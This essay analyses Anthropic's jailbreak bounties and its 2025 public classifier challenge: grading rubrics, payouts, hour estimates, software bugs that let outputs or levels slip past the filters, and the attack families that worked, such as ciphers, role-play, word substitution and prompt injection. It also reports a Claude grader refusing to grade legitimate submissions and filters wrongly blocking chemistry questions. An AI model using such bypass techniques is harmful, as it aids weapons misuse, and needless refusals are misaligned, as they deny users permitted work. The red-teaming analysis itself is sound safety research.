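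Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and outsiders can check only the few answers that the paper prints. Another result in the paper gives it some support, however. The researchers replayed a random tenth of the program's queries on a helpful-only model, and only about 16% produced a passing answer. They attributed the low rate to participants changing the meaning of the questions so much that even an unguarded model no longer answered the original. The rate is low for a model that refuses nothing, though rewording can't explain the whole gap, because some of those queries were probably early probes or abandoned drafts.

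The conclusion also depends on the attacker being a novice. Just as an experienced baker could adapt the general bread recipe to rye, a trained chemist might get real help from an answer about a related, legitimate process, and the rubric points for that answer would then reflect that help. Sharma and colleagues contend only that such answers are not *catastrophically* harmful, because they lack the detail and context needed to carry out the dangerous task.

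The final check that the bounty left out might have removed many of these empty passes. While developing the pipeline, the researchers found that a separate judgment after the rubric score reduced the number of answers that the system marked as harmful but they considered harmless when they read them. They don't explain why the bounty omitted this check. Perhaps a numerical pass mark is easier to defend to a participant who wants to be paid than a model's opinion that the answer missed the point.

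### Errors in the other direction

The grader can also miss real successes, which makes a system look stronger than it is. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge both false positives and false negatives but do not estimate how often either occurred. Their description of the method suggests several ways a useful answer could fail grading.

The rubric contains what five answers from one model have in common. The researchers told the model to drop points that appeared in only one or two of the five, so an answer that gets the same result by an unusual method would miss many of the points. In the baking example, a sound recipe that replaces the long rises with a different technique might score 3 out of 12 and fail. The pipeline compares answers only with what the helpful-only model wrote. If that model is mistaken about a step, a correct answer loses the point and an answer that repeats the mistake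 gains it.

Because the weights are equal, an answer that supplied only the one obscure fact a trained chemist lacked would earn one point and fail, even though it could be harmful.

Disguised answers can also be graded wrongly. The decoding model must undo any cipher without tools, following instructions that another model wrote after reading the prompt. If it garbles the text, a complete answer can score close to zero. In the public challenge, the grading model also sometimes refused to grade a submission.

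It is hard to say whether wrongly passed or wrongly failed answers were more common. The researchers read the high-scoring reports closely and found many empty answers that had passed, but they don't describe a similar review of failed answers, and checking only the passes can't reveal wrong failures. Participants had good reason to complain about those, since their payment depended on the grades, and the feedback and second attempt gave them some chance to fix the problem. My guess is that empty passes were much more common in 2024, when rewording was the main technique, and that wrong failures are a bigger concern with the heavily disguised answers that attackers later used against the filters.

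### What a report paid

In 2024, Sharma and colleagues paid more for reports that answered more of the target questions, up to $15,000. If payment had been proportional, the invented report with seven passes out of ten would have earned $10,500. Anthropic has not published the scale, so the real figure could have been much lower.

The program paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 to participants for answering surveys about their working hours, at $50 per response. No report passed all ten questions by exploiting a weakness in the classifiers, so most of the rest must have gone to partial successes.

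Paying for partial successes kept people interested in a task that nobody completed, and it gave Anthropic a stock of attacks to study. But an answer qualified for payment once it reached half the helpful-only score, so participants had no financial reason to improve it further. Sharma and colleagues list this among their study's limitations and accept that participants might have found more powerful attacks with sufficient incentives. This particularly weakens the result at the stricter mark, where few answers matched an unguarded model's detail, because nobody was paid extra for matching it.

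Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic changed its payment rules when it introduced the $35,000 maximum, starting with the tests of the two-stage system. It increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut them for attacks that got answers to fewer questions. It also added a bonus for "strong passes", which were answers with at least 75% of the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Each additional strong pass multiplied the bounty by 1.05.

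In the baking example, a strong pass would require 8 points, assuming the graders round up as they did for the ordinary pass mark. The invented report had two answers at that level, so its bounty would rise by about 10%. On a bounty of $20,000, raising one more answer from a bare pass to a strong one would add $1,000. That is modest for what might be many hours of work, and most participants would probably still gain more by getting another question answered. If the multipliers compound, eight strong passes would raise a bounty by a factor of $1.05^8$, or about 1.48. Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether the $35,000 maximum includes the bonus. If it does, the most a universal jailbreak could earn before any bonus would be about $23,700.

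At the same time, Anthropic replaced four of the eight target questions and gave participants the old ones with their rubrics, to show what a good answer looked like. Cunningham and colleagues found that sharing these improved the submissions. Anthropic also revised its instructions to put more emphasis on detailed, actionable answers to several questions. Sample rubrics can help people game the grading, though rubrics for retired questions are less useful for that than live ones would be.

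These changes complicate comparisons between rounds, because they affect how many high-risk vulnerabilities participants report as well as how many exist. Lower pay for narrow attacks gives participants less reason to report a method that answers only some of the questions, so the count could fall even if the classifiers did not improve. Higher maximum rewards and sample rubrics should raise the count. New questions could raise or lower it, since the questions in the 2024 round varied so much in difficulty. People outside Anthropic can't tell which effect was larger.

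Under the March 2026 terms, Anthropic pays for each novel, universal jailbreak on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the answers are. The mention of accuracy is new, since the 2024 pipeline only compared answers with other answers. Anthropic has not said whether experts now check the facts or whether grading still relies on the rubric instead.

Anthropic has not published a test for novelty either, although the word also appeared in the 2024 announcement. If two researchers both disguise dangerous terms but use different vocabulary, it is unclear whether they have found one jailbreak or two, and the answer could be worth tens of thousands of dollars to whoever reported second. Participants may get more precise rules in private, but the public terms give only the maximum reward, so an outsider cannot work out what an attack that gets answers to six of the eight questions would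 earn.

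## The 2024 round on a prototype classifier system

The first round lasted about two months, probably in late 2024, since Anthropic had promised to contact successful applicants in the fall and published the results on 3 February 2025. Participants attacked the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by an input filter and an output filter. Sharma and colleagues had made both filters by fine-tuning Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a single exchange could need three runs of a large model.

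Anthropic had already tried a simpler design, in which language models without special training acted as filters by following written instructions. Outside organizations and individuals attacked those filters for the company. Anthropic's post on the paper also thanks Haize Labs, Gray Swan and the UK AI Safety Institute for red-teaming other prototypes. Sharma and colleagues give no results for any of these tests.

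### What participants tried and how far they got

Each participant received ten CBRN questions and a description of how the system was built. Participants therefore knew it had two filters and could work on getting past each one separately. Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows a system's design, because designs tend to leak, and Anthropic published this one soon afterwards.

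Participants tried most known kinds of attack. According to a survey that Sharma and colleagues ran during the program, some led the model towards a harmful request over many turns, and others used role-play or gave it sample answers to imitate. Some hid text in images or codes, or split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. A few used other language models to help write attacks.

HackerOne received 113 reports. Reviewers marked 17 as not applicable, and Sharma and colleagues dropped nine that attacked the wrong domain and two that participants had replaced with resubmissions, which left 85. At the half-detail threshold, none of the 85 passed all ten questions, but nine passed more than six. At the stricter threshold, which required the full detail of a helpful-only model's answer, no report passed more than five, and the best participant passed six with all of their reports combined.

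The hardest question accounts for much of this. Only four reports passed it at half detail, so at most four could have been universal, however well the others did on the remaining nine questions. If Anthropic had chosen ten questions of middling difficulty, the outcome might have been different. However, the top scores probably overstate what participants extracted, because many passing answers gamed the rubric with vague rewordings.

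At least some of the nine reports with seven or more passes would probably have counted as high-risk vulnerabilities under the standard Anthropic adopted later. Sharma and colleagues don't give the total number of queries, so nobody can calculate a discovery rate to compare with the later ones.

### A universal jailbreak through a software fault

One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers investigated and found that Anthropic had deployed the filters incorrectly, which let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer.

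A passage of 128 tokens is about a hundred English words. A single technical term can earn a point under the rubric, and five points out of twelve were enough to pass the one question for which the paper gives a pass mark. A hundred words from the middle of a detailed answer could plausibly earn several points.

Sharma and colleagues put the case in a footnote and did not count it, because the filter had correctly recognized the harmful text and the fault lay in the surrounding software. That is the right decision for judging the classifiers, but it's much less convincing for judging the whole system, because an attacker benefits whichever part fails. A fair count for the round would be no universal jailbreaks through the classifiers and one through the system as a whole.

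The researchers similarly conclude that red teamers should test the deployment as well as the classifiers. They don't say how long the fault lasted or whether other participants benefited from it. If others did, some of the 85 reports include text that a working filter would have cut off, and the classifiers were somewhat better than the scores suggest.

### Estimating the hours

The title of the 2025 paper promises "thousands of hours" of red teaming, but nobody timed the participants. Sharma and colleagues estimated their hours from the logs of the system. They divided time into blocks of equal length, which they called buckets, and counted a participant as working throughout any bucket in which that person sent at least one query. If $B$ is the number of such buckets, added up over all participants, and $d$ is the length of a bucket, the estimate is

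$$\hat{T} = d \times B.$$

The result depends heavily on $d$. If a participant sends queries at 10:02, 10:10, 10:45 and 14:05, the queries fall into three half-hour buckets, for an estimate of an hour and a half. With five-minute buckets, they fall into four, for an estimate of 20 minutes. Short buckets miss the time people spend thinking between queries, while long ones can include breaks such as lunch.

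The researchers chose the length using 69 survey replies in which participants had reported their own hours. They picked the value of $d$ that brought the estimated total for those 69 people closest to their reported total, then applied it to everyone. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours.

To estimate the sampling error, they used a bootstrap, resampling the 69 replies 100,000 times and refitting $d$ each time. They then split the replies 1,000 times into 45 for fitting and 24 for checking, and measured how often the range from the first group contained the hours reported by the second. The usual 90% range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the bootstrap results, was much too narrow. To contain the reported hours 90% of the time, the range had to run from about the 0.05th to the 99.95th percentile. The widened range is 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

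Anthropic's "over 3,000 hours" is evidently the bottom of this interval, rounded down, a more cautious choice than the mean estimate of about 4,700. But the interval covers only chance variation among the replies, not the possibility that participants overstated their hours, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. If everyone had overstated by 50%, the mean estimate would fall to about 3,150 and the bottom of the interval to about 2,160.

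Anthropic told respondents that their $50 for replying did not depend on the hours they reported, which removes one reason to exaggerate. Self-selection bias is harder to remove. People who answer surveys are probably more committed than average and may do more work away from the keyboard, so a bucket length fitted to them could overestimate the hours of someone who sends only occasional queries.

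Automated attacks could also distort the figure, because a script can fill buckets when nobody is working. The researchers checked this by excluding queries that arrived more than 1.5 times as fast as the fastest manual user's, and the mean changed by less than 150 hours, though this check would have missed slower scripts.

If the 183 active participants did nearly all the work, they averaged about 26 hours each, or roughly three hours a week. Most did this in their spare time, and a small group probably did much more. Cunningham and colleagues used the same method with five-minute buckets for the later rounds, so the hours in the two papers may not be comparable.

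Anthropic paid a total of $95,000, or about $20 an hour at the mean estimate of hours worked, $13 at the top of the interval and $29 at the bottom. Most participants must have earned less than that, because there were 183 of them and Anthropic paid for at most 85 reports, some from the same person. An experienced security consultant would probably charge several times as much, so Anthropic got its testing cheaply. The low pay also limits the result, because the best attackers had more profitable things to do.

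### A filter that blocked 44% of ordinary traffic

The most important caveat to this round is that the prototype would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for a product Anthropic could sell. It would also have been expensive to run, since each filter was as large as the model it protected.

The refusals came from how Sharma and colleagues designed the prototype's filters and set their thresholds. A lower blocking threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless messages, and the researchers prioritized robustness in both choices.

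A rough calculation shows how much this may have helped the defense. If the filters blocked 44% of harmless messages at random, the chance of getting answers to ten innocent questions, asked once each, would be $0.56^{10}$, or about 0.3%. Participants could rephrase and try again, and the blocks weren't random. Still, a participant had to make ten weapons questions look more innocent to the filters than nearly half of ordinary messages to Claude. The absence of a universal jailbreak under those conditions is weak evidence about any filter practical enough to deploy.

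How well a classifier system resists attacks depends only partly on how much it refuses. Sharma and colleagues later built a second version of the CBRN filters from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, and this version refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. They then replayed a random tenth of the program's queries against several setups and counted how many produced a passing answer. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ordinary safety training alone, about 14% did. Adding the prototype's input filter cut this to 2%, and adding the output filter as well cut it to 0.5%. The second version did better still, while refusing about one twenty-fifth as much as the prototype.

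The comparison favors the new filters, however, because nobody wrote those queries to get past them. An attacker learns from each block and changes the next attempt, which a recorded query can't do. The researchers concede that the replay may not be fully representative. Later tests with human attackers were less reassuring. Cunningham and colleagues report that red teamers found four jailbreaks that passed all the target questions on a later system of the same two-filter design, which refused under 0.1% of production traffic. By the red teamers' own account, these took an average of 27 hours to find, about as long as the average active participant had spent on the prototype.

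### The improved classifiers and the automated tests

The results Anthropic quotes most often from the 2025 paper are a fall in jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4% and a rise in refusals of only 0.38 percentage points. Both come from a third system, whose filters covered only chemical weapons and guarded the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No bounty participant attacked this system in the 2024 round.

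| System | Filters built from | Domain | Refusals of Claude.ai traffic | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CBRN | About 44% | People, for about two months | No report passed all ten questions; 0.5% of replayed queries |
| Second version | Claude 3.5 Haiku | CBRN | About 1.74% | Replayed queries only | Below 0.5% |
| Chemical-weapons version | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Chemical weapons | 0.38 points more than without filters | Generated attacks only | 4.4%, against 86% without filters |

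To reduce refusals, the researchers wrote a much longer list of permitted topics, from household chemicals to soap-making, and generated harmless training examples from it. They also trained on more data, disguised the training examples in more ways, and reset the thresholds under fixed limits on false alarms. When they left out the examples generated from the list of permitted topics, robustness at the same limit on false alarms fell sharply.

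For the automated test, the researchers wrote ten questions about chemical weapons and combined known jailbreaking techniques to attack them. These included translation, ciphers and rewording by a language model, and some attacks specifically targeted filters. The researchers discarded any attack that failed on a helpful-only model, so all the remaining attacks would work on a system with no defenses. Of the remaining attacks, 5,681 used techniques kept out of the training data. Anthropic describes the test as 10,000 generated prompts and says Claude on its own blocked 14% of them, while the guarded system blocked more than 95%.

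An attacker facing a 4.4% success rate can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance, 100 attempts on one question would almost certainly produce a success. In practice, a technique that fails once usually fails again, and Sharma and colleagues found that no single technique got all ten questions answered. This result is better evidence about universal jailbreaks than the average success rate, but it applies only to the techniques they tested, and the automated tests used a different pass mark from the bounty.

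The researchers also checked whether the output filter fired early enough, since an answer stopped at its last word counts as blocked even though the user has seen nearly all of it. They cut each blocked answer at the point where the filter would have stopped it and had a language model judge whether the remaining text was harmful. In 117 of 10,000 attacks (1.17%), the user would already have seen harmful information.

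Anthropic calls the 0.38-point rise in the refusal rate not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. This means only that the sample was too small to measure the rise precisely, since adding filters can hardly make a system refuse less. The rise amounted to about 19 conversations in the sample. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would refuse about 3,800 more of them.

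These wrongful blocks would affect chemists most. The filters blocked 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry questions, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude already refused. They also wrongly blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Sharma and colleagues found that larger filters made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, and they expect the problem to shrink as models improve.

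### From partial answers to a finished weapon

Suppose a future attacker matched the best participant of 2024, getting full detail on six questions in ten and half the detail on the other four. Sharma and colleagues tried to estimate how much those answers would help someone carry out a real process. They modeled the process as $N$ steps, all of which must succeed. Using made-up round figures, they assumed that a step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer, 50% with half the detail, and 5% with less than that.

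They then assumed that an attacker facing the filters gets a full answer for 60% of steps and a half answer for the other 40%. The chance that a step succeeds is therefore

$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.50 = 0.77,$$

compared with 0.95 for someone with a helpful-only model. The gap looks modest, but it compounds. Over $N$ steps, the filters reduce the chance of success by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.77}\right)^N \approx 1.234^N.$$

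For a process of 10 steps, the chance of finishing falls from 60% to 7%, a factor of about 8. For 50 steps, it falls from 8% to roughly one in 470,000, a factor of about 36,000.

Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction of 100,000 for 50 steps. This probably differs from 36,000 because they drew random samples from the model. The figure of 36,000 compares average chances of success, and a few lucky attackers who draw unusually many full answers raise the average for the guarded system. A typical attacker draws 20 half answers out of 50, which gives a reduction of $(0.95/0.50)^{20}$, or about 380,000. The reported median lies between these two figures, and the paper gives too little detail about the sampling to say exactly why.

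The researchers call the model illustrative and list its simplifications. They believe the 60% is generous to attackers, because it comes from the best of more than a hundred people, who had feedback on their answers and a grader that gave credit for empty ones. Most of the doubt concerns the assumptions that nobody recovers from an error and that the steps are independent.

In the model, one failed step ends the whole attempt. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real people notice when a step hasn't worked and try again. If an attacker can tell when a step has failed and retry it with an answer of the same quality, a step with a half answer succeeds 75% of the time within two tries and 87.5% within three.

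| Tries allowed per step | Success per step, with filters | Success per step, helpful-only model | Reduction over 10 steps | Reduction over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.770 | 0.950 | 8 | 36,000 |
| 2 | 0.899 | 0.998 | 2.8 | 190 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.9999 | 1.7 | 13 |

Allowing two extra tries per step lowers the reduction from 36,000 to 13. The true figure depends on how often a novice can tell that a step has failed, and in some processes the failure may show only at the end. Extra tries also take time and money and attract attention. But a result that changes this much with one assumption can't support a claim about orders of magnitude.

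The 50% figure for half answers is just as uncertain. If an answer with half the detail were 80% as useful as a full one, the reduction over 50 steps would be about 65-fold, even with a single try at each step. It would be more than 36,000-fold if half answers were nearly useless, as many of the reworded ones probably were.

The model draws each step's result independently, so even a lucky attacker almost never gets 50 full answers in a row. A universal jailbreak would break this assumption, because whoever has one gets a full answer every time. Suppose the 60% were instead the share of attackers who had such a method, and the other 40% got half answers throughout. Over 50 steps, the filters would then reduce the average chance of success by a factor of only about 1.7. Nothing in the 2024 results suggests that so many attackers would have a universal jailbreak, but the model's conclusion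 depends on there being none, and the round was testing whether one could be found.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, measure the effect of safeguards in time instead. They assume that an attacker eventually gets the same answers as from an unguarded model but spends longer getting them. If someone needs $r$ answers and would use $Q$ a day, the work takes $r/Q$ days without safeguards and $r/Q + E(r)$ days with them, where $E(r)$ is the time spent on evading the safeguards. The chance of success stays the same and arrives later:

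$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q).$$

Safeguards reduce the risk in this model because some attackers give up before they finish. Suppose a novice needs 50 answers and would use five a day, so the work takes 10 days. If each answer required an extra day of jailbreaking, the work would take 60 days, and anyone who would give up after a month would fail. A universal jailbreak that took 27 hours to find would add only three or four working days, however many answers the novice needed. A novice would probably need longer than an experienced red teamer to find one, but could also copy someone else's.

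Clymer and colleagues also subtract the risk that would exist without any AI system, whereas Sharma and colleagues compare the guarded model only with an unguarded one. Someone with a library and a search engine but no AI might do better than 5% on a step. The time model also has weaknesses. It assumes that novices ask the same questions in the same order with or without safeguards, and its developers describe it as a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

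A bounty can measure how long a red teamer takes to get each further question answered. For 2024, Sharma and colleagues published an estimate of total hours but not how long individual attacks had taken.

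## The public challenge of February 2025

On 3 February 2025, the day it published the results of the 2024 round, Anthropic put a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers online and invited the public to jailbreak it. The demo ran until 10 February and covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic wanted to test the system under real-world conditions, beyond the tests in the paper, and to collect data for improving the classifiers before using them in its products.

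### How the challenge worked

Anyone could enter without applying. The challenge had eight questions arranged as levels, and participants apparently had to pass each level to see the next. In 2024, participants had all ten questions from the start.

Claude graded the answers automatically, again by comparing them with those of an unguarded model. Participants could change their prompts and try again as soon as they saw the verdict, whereas in 2024 they could resubmit a report only once. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, so what participants learned about them early on still applied at the end.

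Anthropic described the demo's filters only as its new technique. They were probably close to the chemical-weapons version in the paper, which needed 23.7% more computing but refused only slightly more ordinary traffic than Claude did without filters. If so, the demo was a harder test for the defense than the 2024 round, because the prototype used in 2024 refused so much that attackers had much less room to find a jailbreak.

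### A fault in the interface and a dispute over data

The first person to reach the end of the challenge did so through a bug. On launch day, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that nobody had yet broken the model by Anthropic's definition, but that a bug in the interface let testers advance through the levels without jailbreaking anything. One of them was Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker who publishes his methods.

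Pliny gave his account ten months later, in the Latent Space podcast episode *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025). He said he had cleared about four levels when the page stopped showing him new questions. He submitted his old answer again, the demo accepted it, and he repeated this until he reached the closing message. He posted a video of it on X. Anthropic replied that it had fixed a bug, that according to its servers no one had won so far, and that people were welcome to keep trying. Pliny was back at the first level and saw little reason to start over.

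Pliny asked in public what testers stood to gain, and whether Anthropic would release the data it was getting from them for free. He expected Anthropic to respond with a bounty, and said he would take part only if it published the dataset. On 5 February Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It did not release the data, and Pliny did not take part.

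This is one party's recollection, and Anthropic gave no reason for adding the prizes. But VentureBeat's report confirms the bug, and the date of the prizes fits his account. His complaint probably had some influence, though Anthropic may also have wanted more entrants.

The prizes only partly addressed the complaint about unpaid work. They went to whoever finished first, with nothing for partial success, so a method that worked on six questions earned no money, though it would have earned some in 2024. Some press coverage missed this difference. ETCentric's *Anthropic Will Award Cash for Jailbreaking AI Defense System* (2025) reported on 6 February that nobody in the earlier program had claimed an award, although Anthropic had paid out $95,000 in that program.

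Pliny's demand that Anthropic release the data is harder to settle. Anthropic had said it wanted data from the challenge, so the participants' work was valuable to the company whether or not they won. But a full release would have included working attacks and answers about chemical weapons. Pliny was willing to accept a delay before publication, and he said that another jailbreaking contest had published its dataset as a condition of his involvement. A delay would have made the attacks safer to publish if Anthropic could first fix the vulnerabilities they exposed, but Anthropic would still have had to remove the answers or publish only a selection of the prompts.

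On the same podcast, one of the hosts said Anthropic had seemed to move the goalposts by insisting on one jailbreak for all eight levels. The record doesn't support this, because VentureBeat described that requirement on the first day. Anthropic later relaxed the requirement by opening the $10,000 prize to someone who used several methods.

### Four finishers in the last two days

No participant passed all eight levels in the first five days, and four did so on the sixth and seventh. Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, announced the first success on X on 9 February. In the post, reproduced by The Decoder (2025), he estimated the effort so far at about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours and said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak yet. The one that Anthropic later confirmed was either found in the last day or so, or Anthropic already had it and hadn't finished judging it.

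Sharma and colleagues reported the results on 13 February, in an update to Anthropic's post about the paper. They counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. The figures for chats and hours match those Leike gave four days earlier, so the final totals may leave out much of the last day.

The count of 339 participants equals the number of people who passed the first question, which suggests that Anthropic left out everyone who tried that question and failed. The four finishers were 1.2% of the 339, and a smaller share of everyone who tried.

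Six people passed the seventh question, and four of them passed the eighth, which was the last. Nearly all the others had dropped out earlier, either because they couldn't pass a question or because they lost interest. The results don't show which questions were hard in themselves, since only people who had passed all the earlier questions could attempt the next.

On average, a participant spent about 11 hours and sent nearly 900 messages, or one every 45 seconds. That is quick for someone reading long technical answers, so some participants may have used scripts, or the estimate of hours may be too low. Anthropic estimated the hours, as it did in 2024, when the uncertainty was large.

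The most successful attacks used codes and ciphers, role-play, harmless words in place of dangerous ones, or prompt injection, which plants instructions in text the model is supposed to treat only as content.

### Why only one method counted as universal

Anthropic reviewed the four finishers' work and decided which of them had used one method for all eight questions.

| Finisher | Anthropic's judgment | Prize |
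|---|---|---|
| Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, as a team | Universal | $20,000 |
| Valen Tagliabue | Not universal; first to pass all eight levels | $10,000 |
| Hunter Senft-Grupp | Borderline universal | A share of $25,000 |
| Andres Aldana | Not universal | A share of $25,000 |

Anthropic had promised only the first two prizes. It also paid the other two finishers in recognition of their effort, which brought the total to $55,000, but it did not say how much of the extra $25,000 each received.

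Tagliabue and Aldana got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods did not meet the criteria in the contest guidelines. According to HackerOne, each had used several separate jailbreaks. Senft-Grupp came closer to meeting the criteria, but he had to make substantial changes for some questions and feed the model parts of the answer on the last one.

There is good reason to doubt a result when the participant fed in parts of the answer. In the invented example of the rye loaf, this would be like typing in the flour blend and the rising times and asking the model to finish the recipe. A novice could not do this, because they would need the model to provide that knowledge. Supplying details might also have helped with the grader, which looked for details in common with an unguarded answer and could have given credit for those the participant had typed in.

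Deciding when a modified method becomes a new one is harder. Pliny raised this on the podcast, pointing out that a participant's inputs change with every question and that some attacks run over several turns. Anthropic's judgments were reasonable on the facts it gave, but it did not publish the prompts or a test that outsiders could apply to them.

The distinction also matters less to an attacker than it did for awarding the prizes. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog, objected on the first day to the goal Anthropic had set. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still expose worrying gaps in the protection. By his standard the defense failed many times rather than once, since 339 people got at least one answer past the filters. Even by a much stricter standard, which counts everyone who ended up with all eight answers, it failed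 four times.

A real process would have more than eight steps, though, and Tagliabue and Aldana would presumably have had to keep inventing jailbreaks. How much that would have slowed them is unknown because Anthropic did not publish any finisher's time.

### What the testing cost

The $55,000 comes to about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours. The 2024 round paid about $20 an hour on the mean estimate of 4,720 hours, and about $29 on the lowest estimate. Nobody earned the average rate in 2025. Five people shared all the money, and more than 330 others received nothing. Asanova told HackerOne that the challenge had demonstrated "the high return on investment for collaborative efforts". The return was high for Anthropic, which had initially offered no money.

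A contest may also attract different people from a paid program. Professionals who needed to be paid for a week's work would have found the odds poor, especially after two unpaid days. Those odds would not have put off people who took part for fun or reputation, some of whom are very good at jailbreaking. Anthropic gave no breakdown of the participants' experience, so it is unclear whether the 339 were stronger or weaker on average than the 183 it had selected the year before.

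### The grader's mistakes

The grader was a version of Claude that could refuse requests. Sharma and colleagues later found that it had refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and about 10% of those on the fourth question. About 1% of the refused submissions on the fourth question would have passed if the researchers had regraded them with a helpful-only model and extra steps for decoding disguised text. That is roughly one in a thousand of all submissions on that question.

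Across the whole challenge, a rerun would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions. Refusals like those on the fourth question cannot explain all of these changes. If 1% of submissions met a refusal and only those outcomes changed, about a quarter of the refusals would have had to change, but only one in a hundred refusals on the fourth question would have become a pass. Refusals on the other questions may have hidden more good answers, or the rerun may have reversed some verdicts that the grader had given. Anthropic did not say how many outcomes changed from fail to pass.

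Most of the people affected ran the grader again. The researchers also regraded the work of the two participants who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth, and the number of finishers stayed at four. They reported no such check for people who stopped earlier. Someone who got a refusal on the fourth question, took it for a failure and gave up would not appear in the final count, though a serious competitor would probably have tried more than once.

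Pliny said that the grader produced many false passes and false failures, and compared it to an arcade game with a broken sensor. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 0.26%, which is Anthropic's measure of how often a rerun would have changed the verdict, because a rerun can repeat the same mistake. If the grader gave credit for a useless answer that mentioned the right terms, as often happened in 2024, a better-equipped copy of it would probably have done the same. Only a chemist reading a sample of the answers could have measured that kind of error, and Anthropic reported no such review.

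### Whether the defense held

The Decoder presented the outcome as a defeat, writing that someone had bypassed all the model's security mechanisms within six days. Earlier coverage was more favorable: Alex Robey, who studies jailbreaks at Carnegie Mellon University, had told MIT Technology Review that the system was "at the frontier of blocking harmful queries", and ETCentric repeated the remark while the challenge was still running and no one had beaten it.

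Sharma and colleagues argue that the challenge was easier than real misuse because participants learned from the grader whether an answer was good enough. A real attacker would have to find out by trying to follow the instructions, which is slow and difficult.

The difference is large for a novice. If a method produces an adequate answer four times in five, a participant with a grader can ask again after each failure and would need about ten attempts to clear eight levels. A novice who took the first answer each time would probably end up with at least one bad answer without knowing it.

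But the same example raises a doubt about the winning method. Clearing a level took one passing answer, so a method that worked only occasionally could have cleared all eight. Under the paper's definition, a universal jailbreak must work reliably. Anthropic did not say how often the winning jailbreak succeeded. If its success rate was low, the challenge's one universal jailbreak was less dangerous than the term suggests.

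Participants also got feedback from the filters themselves. Anyone who attacks a live system can see when a filter has blocked an answer, which is most of what they need to know to get past it. But a real attacker has no grader to judge the answers that get through.

Anthropic also argues that in real use it could watch for users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers, investigate them, and update the classifiers once it found a weakness. Someone who sent 900 messages about chemical weapons in a week would be easy to notice. This argument is strong for people who develop an attack on Anthropic's own service under one account. It is weaker if they spread the work over many accounts, and weaker still for someone who copies a finished method, because that person may never trigger a classifier. Anthropic would first have to learn that the method existed, and a real attacker would not submit successful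 attacks to Anthropic as the challenge's participants did.

Because a jailbreak can be copied, the risk depends on how long the successful team needed, not on the 3,700 hours that 339 people spent in total, most of them without success. Ismailov and Asanova had at most a week. If they each worked twelve hours a day for all seven days, they spent 168 hours, less than 5% of the total, and the real number was probably lower. That much work by two skilled people is a serious obstacle for a lone novice but a small one for a group with money, and it has to be done only once for each version of the classifiers.

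Before the challenge, Anthropic wrote that its classifiers might not prevent every universal jailbreak, but that the ones that got through would take far more effort to find. The outcome fits that forecast but doesn't fully test it, because nobody spent a week putting the same eight questions to the same model without classifiers. There is therefore no figure for how much effort the classifiers added, though it was very likely a lot, since jailbreaks for unguarded models circulate freely.

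Pliny rejects the whole exercise for a different reason. He thinks an experienced attacker who meets a strong filter will quickly switch to another company's model, so locking down one model does little for safety. Willison's small experiment on launch day gives this some support. He put the first of the eight questions to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it answered confidently, with a disclaimer at the end. But that question was easy, so the result proves little about the harder ones. Pliny's objection is strongest when rival models match Claude's knowledge, and it weakens once Claude can help with a step that the others get wrong.

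## The rounds of 2025 and 2026 on the ASL-3 classifiers

Anthropic had run the public challenge partly to collect data for better classifiers, and by May 2025 it had an updated system to test. It would soon need that system because Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May, was the first model for which it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 protections.

### The May 2025 round

For this round, Anthropic gave invited researchers early access to the new classifiers, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. It offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak on CBRN topics. The round closed on 18 May. Four days later, Anthropic moved the participants to a continuing program on Opus 4, which was live by then. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* accordingly lists the bounty under detecting jailbreaks, separately from making the system harder to jailbreak.

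Anthropic published no scores when the round ended, but its redacted *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), released the same month, described the results in general terms. The bounty and other red-teaming had turned up several methods that could extract information of concern. In most cases this information was much worse than what an unguarded model would have given, and Anthropic had found effective remedies for all the methods. The company did not say how many methods there were or how many came from the bounty.

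Anthropic gave more detail about its automated tests. It took attacks from an earlier bounty round that had reached the half-detail threshold and ran them against two systems. The system that had withstood the earlier round scored 93.1%, and the release candidate for Opus 4 scored 98.3%. The release candidate also blocked 99.7% of 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions. Nobody had designed these attacks to beat the new system, so the figures probably overstate its robustness, as the replays of the 2024 queries did.

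Anthropic warned that the production classifiers might be weaker than those in the public challenge, because they were smaller and it had set a lower target for false alarms. Later figures fit that warning. Anthropic never published individual times for the four people who cleared all eight levels of the challenge, but it estimated that each needed at least 33 hours and that the average was 50. On a later two-filter system, participants reported an average of 27 hours for a jailbreak that passed all eight questions. The comparison is rough because Anthropic estimated the first average, participants reported the second, and the questions were different.

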